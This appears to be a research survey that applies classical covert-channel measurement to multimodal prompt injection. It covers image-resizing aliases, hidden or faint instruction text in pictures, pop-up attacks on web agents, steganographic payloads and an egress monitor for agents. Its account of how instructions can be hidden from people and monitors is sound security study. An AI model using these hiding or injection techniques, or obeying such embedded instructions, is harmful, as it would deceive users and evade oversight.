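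The gap is less reassuring than the false flows in Secure Xenix, where an analyst could read the check that blocked a flow and conclude that the flow would never occur. With a model, researchers have measured only how often it follows particular instructions, and an attacker may find others that it follows more often.

### Applying the methods to a model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a shared resource matrix or a noninterference analysis of a multimodal model itself. The closest work analyses the software that runs before or around the model, or tests the model from outside.

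The older methods are best suited to preprocessing, because it is ordinary software whose stages an analyst can list. In one common design described by NVIDIA, the software resizes the image, divides it into tiles and normalises the pixel values.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) analyse the resizing stage exactly in *Certified Interface Aliases*. Before rounding, each pixel of the smaller picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, and the weights are whole numbers in the software they studied. Some patterns of change therefore cancel out completely. They used these patterns to make pairs of pictures that call for different answers but reach the model as identical data, so the model cannot tell them apart, whatever its own weights are. Of 20 resizing configurations, 17 allowed such pairs. The researchers proved that their method could not produce any for the other three.

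This is close to a noninterference result for one stage, because it identifies changes to a picture that provably cannot affect the answer. It is also the reverse of the resizing attack, since the person can see details that the model does not receive. The proof holds only if the researchers have listed everything about the image that reaches the model. A second path that carried the picture at full resolution would invalidate it, much as an operation missing from the manuals invalidated a matrix. The proof does not cover what the model does with the details that survive resizing.

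Evaluators outside the company often lack even a list of processing stages. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) treats a model's image processing as unknown and infers it from the model's answers to test images. One test checks whether the software crops images by placing markers near the edges and asking the model whether it can see them.

The learned encoder is harder to analyze. Its code and weights may be available, but there is no specification of which features of a picture should affect which numbers in the output. A flow analysis of the arithmetic would be possible but nearly useless, because every patch in a typical encoder can influence every output vector, so the tool would flag everything. Kemmerer's matrix would be no more useful. When a specification left an operation's result open, Kemmerer told analysts to assume that the operation could read every shared attribute. For a model,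 that assumption only confirms that a picture can affect anything the model produces. A noninterference proof needs to separate what is allowed to affect an action from what is not, but the encoder mixes a picture's legitimate content and any instruction in the same vectors.

Metere (2026) reached a similar conclusion about leaks in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. Metere cites Kemmerer's matrix but argues that classical analysis needs a system whose workings an analyst can read, whereas an agent's model is opaque and unpredictable. Metere therefore built a monitor for the text, images and audio that an agent sends out, and tested it with fifteen working methods of hiding data. The tests give good evidence about those fifteen methods, but they can't reveal channels that nobody has thought of, which Kemmerer's matrix was meant to find.

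Researchers can prove properties of the software around a model. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the results on agents with fixed plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which applies information-flow control to programs that call language models, credits Wu and colleagues with proving a form of noninterference for a fixed system architecture. Such proofs can establish limits on what happens to a model's output without explaining how a picture influenced it.

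Evaluators can also test for interference directly. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), researchers alter an image that has no bearing on a question, or irrelevant text that accompanies an image, and check whether the answer changes. If the model would otherwise have given the same answer, a change shows that the irrelevant input had an effect. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence of noninterference, which has to hold for every possible input, because an attacker can search for one the test did not include.

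## How were covert channels measured and rated?

Once evaluators knew that a channel worked on the running system, they had to estimate how fast it could leak information. The Orange Book required developers of systems in class B2 or higher to determine the maximum bandwidth of every channel they identified, by measurement or engineering estimation. Most decisions about what to do with a channel depended on its maximum bandwidth.

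### Measuring for the worst case

How much a channel carries depends on what everybody else on the machine is doing. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) illustrates this with a machine that has two states, 0 and 1, and one command, which flips the state. Users X, Y and Z can all give the command and see the state. X tries to send Y a bit by flipping the state or leaving it alone, and each trial lasts from one time Y looks at the state to the next. If Y knows what Z has done, the channel carries 1 bit per trial. If Y doesn't know, and Z is equally likely to make an odd or even number of flips, Y learns nothing about X's bit and the capacity is zero. If Y doesn't know, but Z makes an odd number of flips in only 20% of trials, the machine behaves like the binary symmetric channel described earlier and carries 0.28 bits per trial.

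An evaluator can't predict what other programs will do, and an attacker may be able to wait until the machine is lightly loaded. Gligor therefore told evaluators to assume that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves and that every symbol arrives intact. This can overstate the real rate considerably, because other programs can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, though on a lightly loaded machine they may hardly reduce it.

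Evaluators also timed the fastest operations available, since an attacker would choose them. In Unix, about ten to forty operations can change or detect a typical covert channel variable. The computer also has to switch between the two programs at least twice for each bit, and the time this takes varies. Gligor advised measuring the switching time many times, for example a hundred thousand, and keeping the smallest value. A real sender and receiver would also need time to agree when each bit starts, but evaluators counted this as zero because they could not know what the two had arranged.

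All of these choices raise the estimate. Gligor limited them by requiring that the timings come from a realistic scenario. For example, the Unix operation "chsize" changes a file's size, and it runs faster when expanding the file than when shrinking it. But expanding a file this way does not change the number of free disk blocks, so nobody can use the faster version to signal through that number. An evaluator who timed it anyway would get too high an estimate, and the designers might then slow the system down more than necessary.

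Finally, the measurements had to be repeatable so that independent evaluators could check them. Gligor asked developers to record the speed of the components, the sizes of the memory and cache, and how they had set up the machine. Memory size matters because a computer with little memory spends more time moving data to and from disk. This slows its operations, so the same software may appear to leak less than it would on a machine with more memory.

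### Counting the possible messages

Gligor's guide illustrates Millen's 1989 method with a channel in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 Model 80. Unix describes each file in a record called an inode and keeps the inodes in use in a fixed-size table. The sender, which has access to secrets, can take the last place in the table by opening a file, or free it by closing the file. The receiver then tries to open a file of its own. If the attempt fails because the table is full, the receiver records a 1. If it succeeds, the receiver records a 0 and closes the file.

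In Gligor's guide, opening a file takes 12 milliseconds whether or not the attempt succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds. Each bit also requires two switches between programs, which take 3 milliseconds each. The total time per bit depends on whether it is a 0 or a 1 and on the state in which the previous bit left the table.

| Table beforehand | Bit sent | What the two programs do | Time (ms) |
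|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Receiver fails to open a file | 18.0 |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens one and closes it | 18.4 |
| Not full | 0 | Receiver opens a file and closes it | 18.2 |
| Not full | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver fails to open one | 30.0 |

Millen's idea was to count how many different messages fit into a given time. Let F(t) be the number of messages that take exactly t milliseconds if the table starts full, and G(t) the number if it starts with a free place. Every message begins with a 0 or a 1, and what follows is a shorter message, so

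F(t) = F(t − 18.0) + G(t − 18.4)

G(t) = G(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30.0)

Over long periods both numbers grow exponentially. We can therefore replace F(t) with A·xᵗ and G(t) with B·xᵗ, where x is the growth factor per millisecond. Dividing by xᵗ and rearranging gives

A(1 − x^−18) = B·x^−18.4

B(1 − x^−18.2) = A·x^−30

Multiplying these two equations together removes A and B:

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

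The largest solution is x ≈ 1.03356. (The guide prints 1.003356, with an extra zero, which would not give the capacity it reports.) In t milliseconds the sender can choose among roughly xᵗ messages, so it can send about t·log₂ x bits. The capacity is therefore log₂ x, or about 0.04763 bits per millisecond, which is 47.63 bits per second.

### The simpler formula

Tsai and Gligor (1988), in *A bandwidth computation model for covert storage channels and its applications*, had already proposed a formula that needs no equation-solving. It takes every transition to be equally common and, in the usual case, to carry one bit:

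B = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and restore the conditions for the next bit, and Tcs is the time for one switch between programs. For the inode table, these are 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds. With two switches, the total is 21.15 milliseconds, which is also the plain average of the four times in the table. The rate is therefore 47.28 bits per second.

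The two results differ by less than 1%, because the best code uses the slow transition less often. With this code, a sender who finds a free place in the table fills it about 45% of the time instead of 50%. Each step then carries about 0.99 bits on average instead of 1, but the average step shortens to 20.8 milliseconds, so the data rate is slightly higher.

For Secure Xenix, Gligor reported differences of at most 20% where a 0 and a 1 took similar times to send. The gap can be much larger when a designer slows only some operations. If every failed attempt to open a file takes an extra 1.96 seconds, the Tsai–Gligor formula gives 1 bit per second for the inode table, but Millen's equation gives about 2.5 with the same times. A 0 is still quick to send, so the sender can transmit a long run of 0s before each slow 1 and encode information in the run's length. An evaluator who assumed equal numbers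 of 0s and 1s would miss this higher rate.

Gligor's guide also applies both methods to a second channel in Secure Xenix. A program with access to secrets either puts a file in a directory or leaves the directory empty, and a program without that access tries to delete the directory, which Unix allows only if it is empty. The guide gives 0.512 bits per second by Millen's method and 0.572 by the simpler formula. The first figure looks like a mistake, because a capacity is a maximum and cannot be lower than a rate the same channel achieves. It also does not match the solution for x printed beside it, which implies a somewhat higher capacity, though still below 1 bit per second.

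Gligor preferred Millen's method partly because it finds the maximum and partly because evaluators have to write down exactly what the sender and receiver do to draw up a table like the one above. People who use the shorter formula can disagree without noticing about what counts as preparing for the next bit.

### What counted as fast

The Orange Book offered three reference points, each with a reason.

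- **Above 100 bits per second**, a channel counted as "high" bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display them.
- **Below 1 bit per second**, a channel was acceptable in most settings. Every system that handled several levels of secrecy had some slow channels deep in its design, and removing them could be very expensive.
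- **Above 0.1 bits per second**, the system should, where possible, be able to audit the channel's use. Auditing did not have to slow the system down, and it gave administrators a way to notice a serious leak and act on it.

On this scale, the inode table channel, at 47.63 bits per second, is too fast to leave unaddressed, though it does not rate as "high". The directory channel is acceptable if someone can audit it.

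Gligor described three ways to respond to a known channel. The most thorough is to **eliminate** it, usually by ending the sharing that makes it possible. If each security level has its own section of memory, a program at one level can't detect whether a program at another has filled its section. Designers can also remove the feature that leaks. Lampson's bill can't carry messages if the system doesn't charge for usage and gives everyone the same fixed limits. But some features are hard to give up. Unix programs rely on the rule that a directory containing files can't be deleted, so the directory channel has to stay.

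The second response is to **limit** the channel. Moskowitz and Kang wrote capacity per unit of time, for a channel whose symbols are independent of one another, as

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T)

where E(T) is the average time a symbol takes. The formula shows two places to intervene. Adding noise increases H(X|Y), the receiver's remaining uncertainty, and adding delay increases E(T).

Gligor gives an example of each. Unix systems normally numbered new processes in order, so a receiver could start two processes and see from their numbers whether the sender had started one in between. In most systems this channel could carry from 10 to 500 bits per second, and choosing the numbers at random could make its capacity negligible. Delay suits channels like the inode table, in which the receiver learns something from an error message. These errors are rare in normal work, so ordinary users will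 seldom notice if designers delay the message. Gligor recommends adjustable delays, because the same operating system leaks faster on faster hardware.

The third response is to leave the channel open and **audit** it, so that anyone who uses it risks being caught. Auditing is difficult because programs open and close files for ordinary reasons, and an auditor may not be able to tell from a log whether a program did so to send a message, or which of two programs was the sender. Users can also spread their signals over several channels so that each one appears to carry only noise. Even when auditors are certain that somebody used a channel, they generally can't tell from the log what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it first. For some timing channels, auditing isn't practical.

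Taken together, the Orange Book's recommendations were that developers should first eliminate covert channels above 0.1 bits per second where they could, then reduce any that remained to 1 bit per second or less where they could, and provide auditing for those still above 0.1 bits per second. Gligor called the policy for channels below that rate "don't care".

### What a rating certified

The Orange Book sorted systems into classes, and the top three required a search for covert channels. Class B2 required a search for storage channels. Class B3 added timing channels, in which the receiver measures how long something takes. Class A1 required formal methods in the analysis, which Gligor took to mean that developers should estimate bandwidth with Millen's method or an equally rigorous one.

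At all three classes, developers also had to provide a way to audit storage channels, state the bandwidth of any they could not audit, and test whether their countermeasures worked. They could estimate a channel's capacity before countermeasures were applied, but in Gligor's reading, they always had to measure what it could still carry afterward (its residual capacity).

None of the classes set a maximum rate. Millen recalled in 1999 that the figures were only guidelines, which officials kept revising and expanding. A system could reach class B2 with a channel faster than 1 bit per second. The rating certified that the developers had searched for channels, measured them and disclosed the results. Gligor left the limits to the accreditors, the officials who approved a system for use in a particular place.

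### Limits without a policy

Gligor acknowledged that the Orange Book's values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were not based on any specific policy. They reflected a judgment that handling channels slows a system down, that 1 bit per second is tolerable in most places, and that 100 bits per second is about as fast as an old terminal. None of this accounts for what the system protects, and Gligor gave two examples of how much that matters.

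In one of Gligor's examples, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 by 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. A spy using a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second needs around 200 seconds per image and can steal at most 18 in an hour. That is less than 0.2% of the collection, and an hour of continuous leaking would probably show up in an audit. Gligor concluded that 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" level, could be acceptable there.

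The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for a login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the rate above which the Orange Book recommends auditing, leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. The spy can then read the user's traffic for the rest of the session. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking the key takes almost nine hours, by which time it is no longer in use.

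The limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million. The key example is more convincing because a key has a definite length and lifetime, and dividing the length by the lifetime gives the limit. The satellite example depends on the images being about equally valuable, but a spy who knew which 18 to take might do serious damage with 0.2% of the collection. Gligor did acknowledge that information about where the images came from may be far more sensitive than the images themselves and may need separate protection.

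Speed is also a poor guide to which channel an attacker will choose. Channels that depend on how the processor divides its time between programs could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on a workstation of the period, but background activity makes them awkward to use. The directory channel is far slower but perfectly reliable. That reliability makes it easier to audit correctly, so a careful spy might prefer a noisier channel, such as the one based on process numbers.

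The reference points also became outdated. By 1999, Millen found it hard to consider 100 bits per second high, because some hardware channels ran at thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. Even at 1 bit per second, a rate considered acceptable, a 512-bit key leaks in under nine minutes. A 20-token instruction, which carries at most 340 bits under the earlier assumptions, would take less than six minutes.

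### Several channels at once

The Orange Book rated each channel separately, but an attacker can combine channels, which evaluators called aggregation. In serial aggregation, the sender sets several variables before handing control to the receiver, so it sends many bits for each pair of switches between programs. In parallel aggregation, several senders and receivers run at the same time on different processors.

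Gligor offered a rough way to estimate the effect. For both kinds, the evaluator sets the switching time to zero, and for parallel channels also adds the rates together. If we leave the switching time out of the Tsai–Gligor formula for the inode table, the rate rises from 47.28 to about 66 bits per second. Adding the rates matters more, since ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each count as acceptable but could together carry 9 bits per second. The Orange Book neither required nor recommended considering the effect of combining channels. Gligor did recommend it, while noting that some channels can't be combined.

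### Why capacity can mislead

Moskowitz and Kang illustrated their warning about short messages with an imaginary channel that never makes an error but gets slower each time someone uses it. The first bit takes 1 tick (an arbitrary unit of time), the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in total, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

which approaches zero as n grows. The capacity of the channel is therefore zero, but it delivers any 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks.

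If a tick is a millisecond, sending 10 bits takes about one second and 20 bits about 17 minutes, while a 64-bit key would take more than 500 million years. The capacity of zero correctly suggests that sending such a key is impractical, but it doesn't rule out a leak of 10 bits.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed to supplement capacity with a "small message criterion", which has three parts:

- **Length.** How many bits are in the message that must not get through?
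- **Time.** How quickly would it have to arrive to do harm? A 10-bit message may matter if it takes a second and not if it takes a week.
- **Fidelity.** How accurate must the received version be? Below some level of accuracy, a damaged message may no longer be a threat.

A system's owners would then set a limit, for instance no more than a certain number of bits within an hour at 90% fidelity, and could tighten it for more sensitive data. Gligor's limit for the encryption key already follows this pattern, since it starts from a 64-bit message and an eight-hour deadline. Moskowitz and Kang proposed no values of their own. They kept capacity in the analysis because a criterion for small messages does not protect against a slow leak of a large file.

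Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, later used this idea to distinguish two kinds of system. A small, fixed amount of information is enough to compromise the first kind, while the second fails only if a channel sustains a high enough rate. Gligor's key generator is an example of the first kind, and his satellite archive is an example of the second. Carrara and Adams therefore challenged the traditional reliance on Shannon capacity and proposed a different measure, steganographic capacity.

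### Channels that deliver once

Moskowitz and Kang's other example was a channel that delivers 100 bits without error in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, because 100 bits averaged over unlimited time come to zero bits per tick. Gligor called channels that transfer a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist "transient". Bandwidth calculations normally apply only to channels that can run indefinitely, but Gligor warned against ignoring transient channels that could leak a large volume of data.

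A picture that a user gives to an AI model is much like a transient channel. It has a fixed number of pixels, it reaches the model all at once, and any instruction it contains either gets through on that occasion or doesn't. A rate in bits per second is not very informative here, because it depends on the period chosen. The rate would be enormous over the fraction of a second in which the software reads the file, and close to zero over the months in which the attacker sends nothing else. The useful measure is the number of bits one picture can deliver, together with how reliably they arrive.

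Gligor's condition about volume does not carry over, however, because an instruction may need so few bits.

An attacker limited to one delivery also has a disadvantage that capacity doesn't measure. Shannon's codes approach capacity by spreading each message over many uses of a channel, so that the errors average out. An attacker with one picture has to fit any repetition or error correction into that picture, which leaves less room for the message. One picture may therefore reliably deliver far fewer bits than a capacity calculation suggests, especially if the channel is noisy.

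For images, time matters least of the three parts of the small message criterion, because the whole image arrives at once. Length corresponds to the payload. Fidelity is harder to define for an instruction than for a key. A key with one wrong bit will not decrypt anything until the thief finds the error, but a model can often understand a sentence with several wrong letters. But one wrong character in an email address can prevent stolen data from reaching the attacker. A tester would have to decide which errors still leave the attacker with a usable result.

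The comparison holds only for a single picture. An assistant that takes a new screenshot after every action, or listens to a continuous recording, gives the attacker a lasting channel, so a rate per screenshot or per second makes sense again. If a document contains twenty pictures, the attacker can divide an instruction among them, much as a spy could combine twenty slow channels, so the whole document could carry more than the limit set for each picture.

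## How much readable text can an image deliver?

Readable text is the simplest payload to put in an image and the easiest to measure, because a tester can compare the words in the image with the words the model read.

### From wrong labels to whole instructions

The earliest typographic attacks only made a model misclassify a picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Some of its artificial neurons responded both to a thing and to its written name. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Using only pen and paper, the researchers put wrong labels on common objects, which often changed how CLIP classified them.

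In a larger test, Goh and colleagues printed text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. CLIP had classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the text. With "trash" printed on them, it classified 95.4% as waste containers. With "shark", it classified 62.2% as great white sharks, but with a row of dollar signs, it classified only 36.4% as piggy banks. The attacker gained little control in terms of information, because Goh and colleagues listed only nine target labels that worked reasonably well, and a choice among nine carries at most 3.2 bits.

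CLIP only output a label in these tests, so a written word could only change that label. Later models write answers and use tools, and they can act on a whole sentence in a picture. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues in which instructions in a picture diverted a model from its assigned task. How much instruction text an attacker can deliver this way depends first on how much text the model can read from one picture.

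### How much text a model can read

Developers have measured how much readable text an image can deliver because they want to make long documents cheaper to process. A page of text can take up fewer tokens as a picture than as typed text.

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly to transcribe documents. They used 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. The software shrank every page to a fixed size, and the model received it as either 64 or 100 vision tokens. The table shows how accurately the model transcribed pages of different lengths, with the number of text tokens per vision token in brackets.

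| Text tokens on the page | Pages | With 64 vision tokens | With 100 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 96.5% (10.5) | 98.5% (6.7) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 85.9% (15.1) | 96.8% (9.7) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 79.3% (16.5) | 91.5% (10.6) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 59.1% (19.7) | 87.1% (12.6) |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as about 97% accuracy below ten text tokens per vision token and about 60% near twenty, though the 60% figure is based on four pages. Accuracy also depends on more than the ratio. At roughly 10.5 text tokens per vision token, the model scored 96.5% on short pages and 91.5% on longer ones. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because longer documents have more complicated layouts and their letters blur when the software shrinks the page. True accuracy was probably somewhat higher than the table shows, since the scoring also penalised formatting differences.

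General-purpose models, which are not trained specifically for this, achieve a lower ratio of text tokens to vision tokens. In *Text or Pixels?*, Li, Lan and Zhou (2025) hid a number in a long irrelevant passage, turned the passage into an image and asked the model for the number. They lengthened the passage until accuracy fell more than three percentage points below the score for typed text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini stayed within that limit with about 1,270 text tokens in an image of 783 vision tokens, and about 2,350 in one of 1,258. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did so with about 1,290 text tokens in 635 vision tokens, and 2,370 in 998. These results range from 1.6 to 2.4 text tokens per vision token. Accuracy dropped quickly with longer passages.

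The task resembles reading a hidden instruction in that the model had to pick out a short message from a full page. It did not have to transcribe the rest, so the test can't measure how much of the page it could have read correctly.

Ratios for commercial models also depend on how each company counts tokens. *Pixels for Programs?* (Bhalgami, 2026) sent program code to commercial models as text and as images. Anthropic's service counted 0.135 image tokens for each text token, OpenAI's counted 0.194 and Google's counted 0.242. On one Gemini model, a page with 800 lines of code counted as 2,322 image tokens, while 1,200 lines spread over two pages counted as 516. The paper did not test whether the models could read the code. A limit based on a company's reported image tokens would therefore restrict a billing unit, which may not consistently reflect how much text an image can deliver.

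### Why reading fails

Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, looked for the point at which an image contains too much text for a model to read. They turned passages from novels, laws, newspapers and three other kinds of writing into images with increasing amounts of text. They shuffled large blocks of each passage so that the model they tested, DeepSeek-OCR, could not rely on the passage's original order. The model received each image as 64, 100, 256 or 400 vision tokens, depending on the image's resolution. They scored each transcription by the number of single-character corrections it needed, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1.

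As the text grew longer, the model went through three phases. In the stable phase, it made almost no errors. In the unstable phase, it transcribed some pictures well and others badly, even when they contained the same amount of text. In the collapse phase, the error score jumped above 0.6 and the transcription was useless. With more vision tokens, the unstable and collapse phases began at greater text lengths.

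Zhuang and colleagues attribute the unstable phase to patch alignment, because the borders between the encoder's patches can cut through letters. To test this, they slid badly transcribed pictures across the patch grid a few pixels at a time and kept the best result for each. In the unstable phase, nearly all error scores fell below 0.05, so the text was still recoverable. In the collapse phase, sliding the picture did not help.

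Letter size doesn't explain the collapse, although long texts usually have to be printed smaller to fit. Zhuang and colleagues pasted 150 short texts (under 5,000 characters) and 150 long ones (over 15,000) onto blank canvases of the same size, with equally small letters in both groups. The model read the short texts better and still failed on the long ones. The researchers concluded that the vision tokens could not hold so much text. The comparison doesn't fully separate the encoder's limits from those of the language model, which also had to write a much longer transcription without losing its place. But extra vision tokens postponed the collapse, which points to the encoder.

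Their scaling law combines the results in a difficulty score:

Z = w₀ + 2.91 log V + 5.53 log G

G is the number of characters per vision token, V is the number of lines of text that fit into the height of one patch, and w₀ is a constant for each resolution. Reading is stable when Z is below −2.3 and collapses when Z is above 2.0. G has a greater weight than V, so the amount of text per token matters more than how tightly the lines are packed. By the paper's calculation, if V is fixed, collapse comes at about 2.2 times the length at which errors begin, whatever the resolution. When someone adds text without changing the layout, more lines also fall within each patch, and the same equation gives a factor of about 1.85.

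Zhuang and colleagues then applied the law to two general models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-8B. They kept the two weights, refitted only the constant, and found the same three phases. All three models cut pictures into patches, and the texts were mostly English, so other designs and scripts may behave differently. The shuffled blocks still contained long stretches of normal prose, in which a model can guess a blurred word from the words around it. Surrounding words would help less with an email address or a password.

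### One picture in bits

DeepSeek-OCR's vocabulary has about 129,000 entries, so each text token carries at most 17 bits. At ten text tokens per vision token, a picture of 100 vision tokens holds about 1,000 text tokens, or at most 17,000 bits. The 20-token instruction in the earlier example contains at most 340 bits, a fiftieth of that. Even at the lower ratio of two text tokens per vision token, the picture would hold 200 text tokens, ten times the instruction's length. A picture of 100 vision tokens is also small, since Gemma 4 allows up to 1,120.

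The figure of 17,000 bits is the maximum for 1,000 tokens of text. A better model might read more text from the same vision tokens, so the figure isn't an upper bound on what the picture could carry. The amount demonstrated so far is lower than 17,000 bits, because the test pages contained predictable English and the transcriptions contained errors.

These errors could matter for a short message. If each token had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a 20-token instruction would arrive without errors only 54% of the time. But an attacker who needs only 20 tokens can make the letters large, which puts the model far inside the stable phase. Of the three parts of the small message criterion, length is therefore no obstacle, and fidelity seldom is for plain text.

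The model's ability to read the text therefore rarely limits this route. Attackers have more trouble keeping people from noticing the text and getting the model to act on it. The studies by Wei, Li and Zhuang and their colleagues measured how faithfully models read text, but did not test whether they would obey it.

### Keeping the text from being noticed

An attacker who hides the text may succeed far less often, according to a study by Nagaraja and colleagues. They sent each photograph to GPT-4-turbo five times in every configuration. The twelve versions of their command succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials when written in conspicuous purple letters. They then tried the eight best versions in five smaller sizes. Success averaged 38% at the largest of these sizes, 10% at the middle one and zero at the smallest.

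Matching the letters' colour to the background had a similar effect. The method that blended the text most thoroughly succeeded in at most 10% of trials, and a second method in at most 25%. The 64% reported earlier came from the third method, which gave all the letters one colour. Nagaraja and colleagues estimated visibility from how much the pixels had changed, so it is unclear how many people would have spotted the text.

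They attributed most failures with faint text to the model not detecting it. But they recorded only whether the model produced the intended output, so they couldn't tell whether it had missed the command or read it and ignored it. One comparison suggests that the model sometimes ignored commands it had read, because a change in wording raised success from 41% to 64% while the colour and brightness of the letters stayed the same.

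Newer models differ widely. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested whether text in an image could get three commercial models to call a tool. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| How the text appeared | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, in full contrast | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| In letters of 8 pixels | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| At the lowest contrast tested | 0 | 0 | 77 |
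| Away from the top | 1–18 | 0–14 | 36–63 |

Small or faint letters removed most or all of the effect on Claude and GPT-5.5 but made little difference for Gemini, so an attacker targeting Gemini could hide the text with little loss of effect. The last row is hard to explain by legibility, because text is no harder to read lower in an image. Position probably affects how much importance the model gives the text.

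These measurements also show that the 17,000 bits can't serve as an estimate for hidden text, because small or faint lettering uses up some of the spare capacity, and how much depends on the model. No one appears to have published a measurement of how many words a picture can deliver without people noticing them.

An attacker may not need faint text, because people and agents also overlook what seems normal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed ordinary-looking, plainly legible pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups asked the visitor to sign in again, pass a security check or allow notifications. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and had an unrelated task such as finding the cheapest television. Without a defence, it downloaded a file, typed into the attacker's sign-in page or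 granted a permission in 92% of runs when it worked from screenshots alone, and in 89% when it also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

The text in the pop-up only had to prompt one click. The harmful part, which the pop-up never mentioned, came from the attacker's own file or page. The button's destination was in the page's code, which a screenshot doesn't show. A limit on the number of words in a picture would hardly affect this attack.

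*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents on ten apps and found that all five were vulnerable to instructions in content that other users could have posted. How realistic a screen looked did not predict whether the attack worked, though a realistic screen may keep a person from becoming suspicious. The test covered only the agent's next action, so it doesn't show how often an attack would have caused harm.

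### Reading without obeying

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, write that the success of a typographic attack depends on whether the model can read the text and whether it refuses to comply. An attack success rate combines the two, so a low rate can mean that the model couldn't read the text or that it refused.

An experiment that varies only the size of the letters can help separate them. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) printed 1,000 harmful requests in black on white and showed the images to four models. The text wasn't hidden, and the user's message told the models to follow it, so we can learn little about noticeability from the results. With 6-pixel letters, the models complied with between 0.3% and 24% of the requests. Compliance rose until the letters reached about 10 pixels and then levelled off, which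 suggests that the models could read nearly everything from that size upward.

Compliance settled at levels that varied more than tenfold between models. GPT-4o complied with 6% to 8% of the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 16% to 22%, Qwen3-VL-4B with 41% to 48% and Mistral Large 3 with 73% to 76%. Since larger letters made no further difference, the gaps between models most likely reflect how readily each one complies rather than how well it reads the text.

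Compliance also depends on whether the request is typed or shown as an image. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the same requests when they were typed, and Claude with 47%. The difference was smaller for Mistral (85% typed, about 75% as an image), and there was almost none for Qwen. *Render Before Reading* also found that models act less often on instructions in images, but these results show that the effect is weak in some models.

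A low success rate for a single command can overstate how well a model is protected, because an attacker can try others. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared instructions in typed documents with the same instructions in pictures of the pages. When the attacker tried one version of an instruction to add something to the answer, the success rate for a Qwen model was 37 percentage points lower with pictures. When the attacker could try up to eight differently worded versions and needed only one to succeed, the gap shrank to 3 points. With GPT-5-nano, a significant gap remained however many versions the attacker tried.

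## How much do steganographic instructions deliver?

An attacker can hide a steganographic instruction much better than faint text because it contains no letters that higher contrast would expose, though something has to decode it before a model can follow it. A picture can hold a lot of hidden data, but the evidence that models act on such data is much weaker.

### One bit per colour value

A computer usually stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. Each number takes up 8 bits, and the last bit, called the least significant bit, only determines whether the number is even or odd. In least-significant-bit (LSB) hiding, the sender overwrites that bit with one bit of the message. This changes the number by at most 1, which is too little for a person to see. According to *Steganographic Codes*, about half of the numbers need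 no change because their last bit already matches the message.

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 colour values, so it can hold 3,145,728 bits at one bit per value. At 17 bits per token, that is about 185,000 tokens, or more than 9,000 copies of the 20-token instruction from the earlier example.

This space is useful only to a receiver who knows which bits to read, in what order, and how to turn them into letters. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who, in 2018, emailed himself a picture of a sunset with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden in it. The company's intrusion detection system did not detect them. The recipient of such a picture needs a program that matches the one that hid the files to recover them.

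A model that processes a picture does not run such a program. Its encoder produces vectors that help the model describe the picture, and ordinary training does not obviously reward learning a code based on even and odd values. The figure of 3,145,728 bits therefore describes the channel between the sender and a matching decoder. If we measure the model's actions instead, the capacity could be close to zero.

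### Payload, detectability and robustness

Storage space is a poor measure of a hiding method, even when the receiver has the right decoder. Shannon's capacity is no better, because it leaves out the risk of detection. Moskowitz, Chang and Newman therefore proposed replacing it with "capability", which combines how much a method can carry, how easily someone can detect the hidden content, and how well that content survives changes to the carrier.

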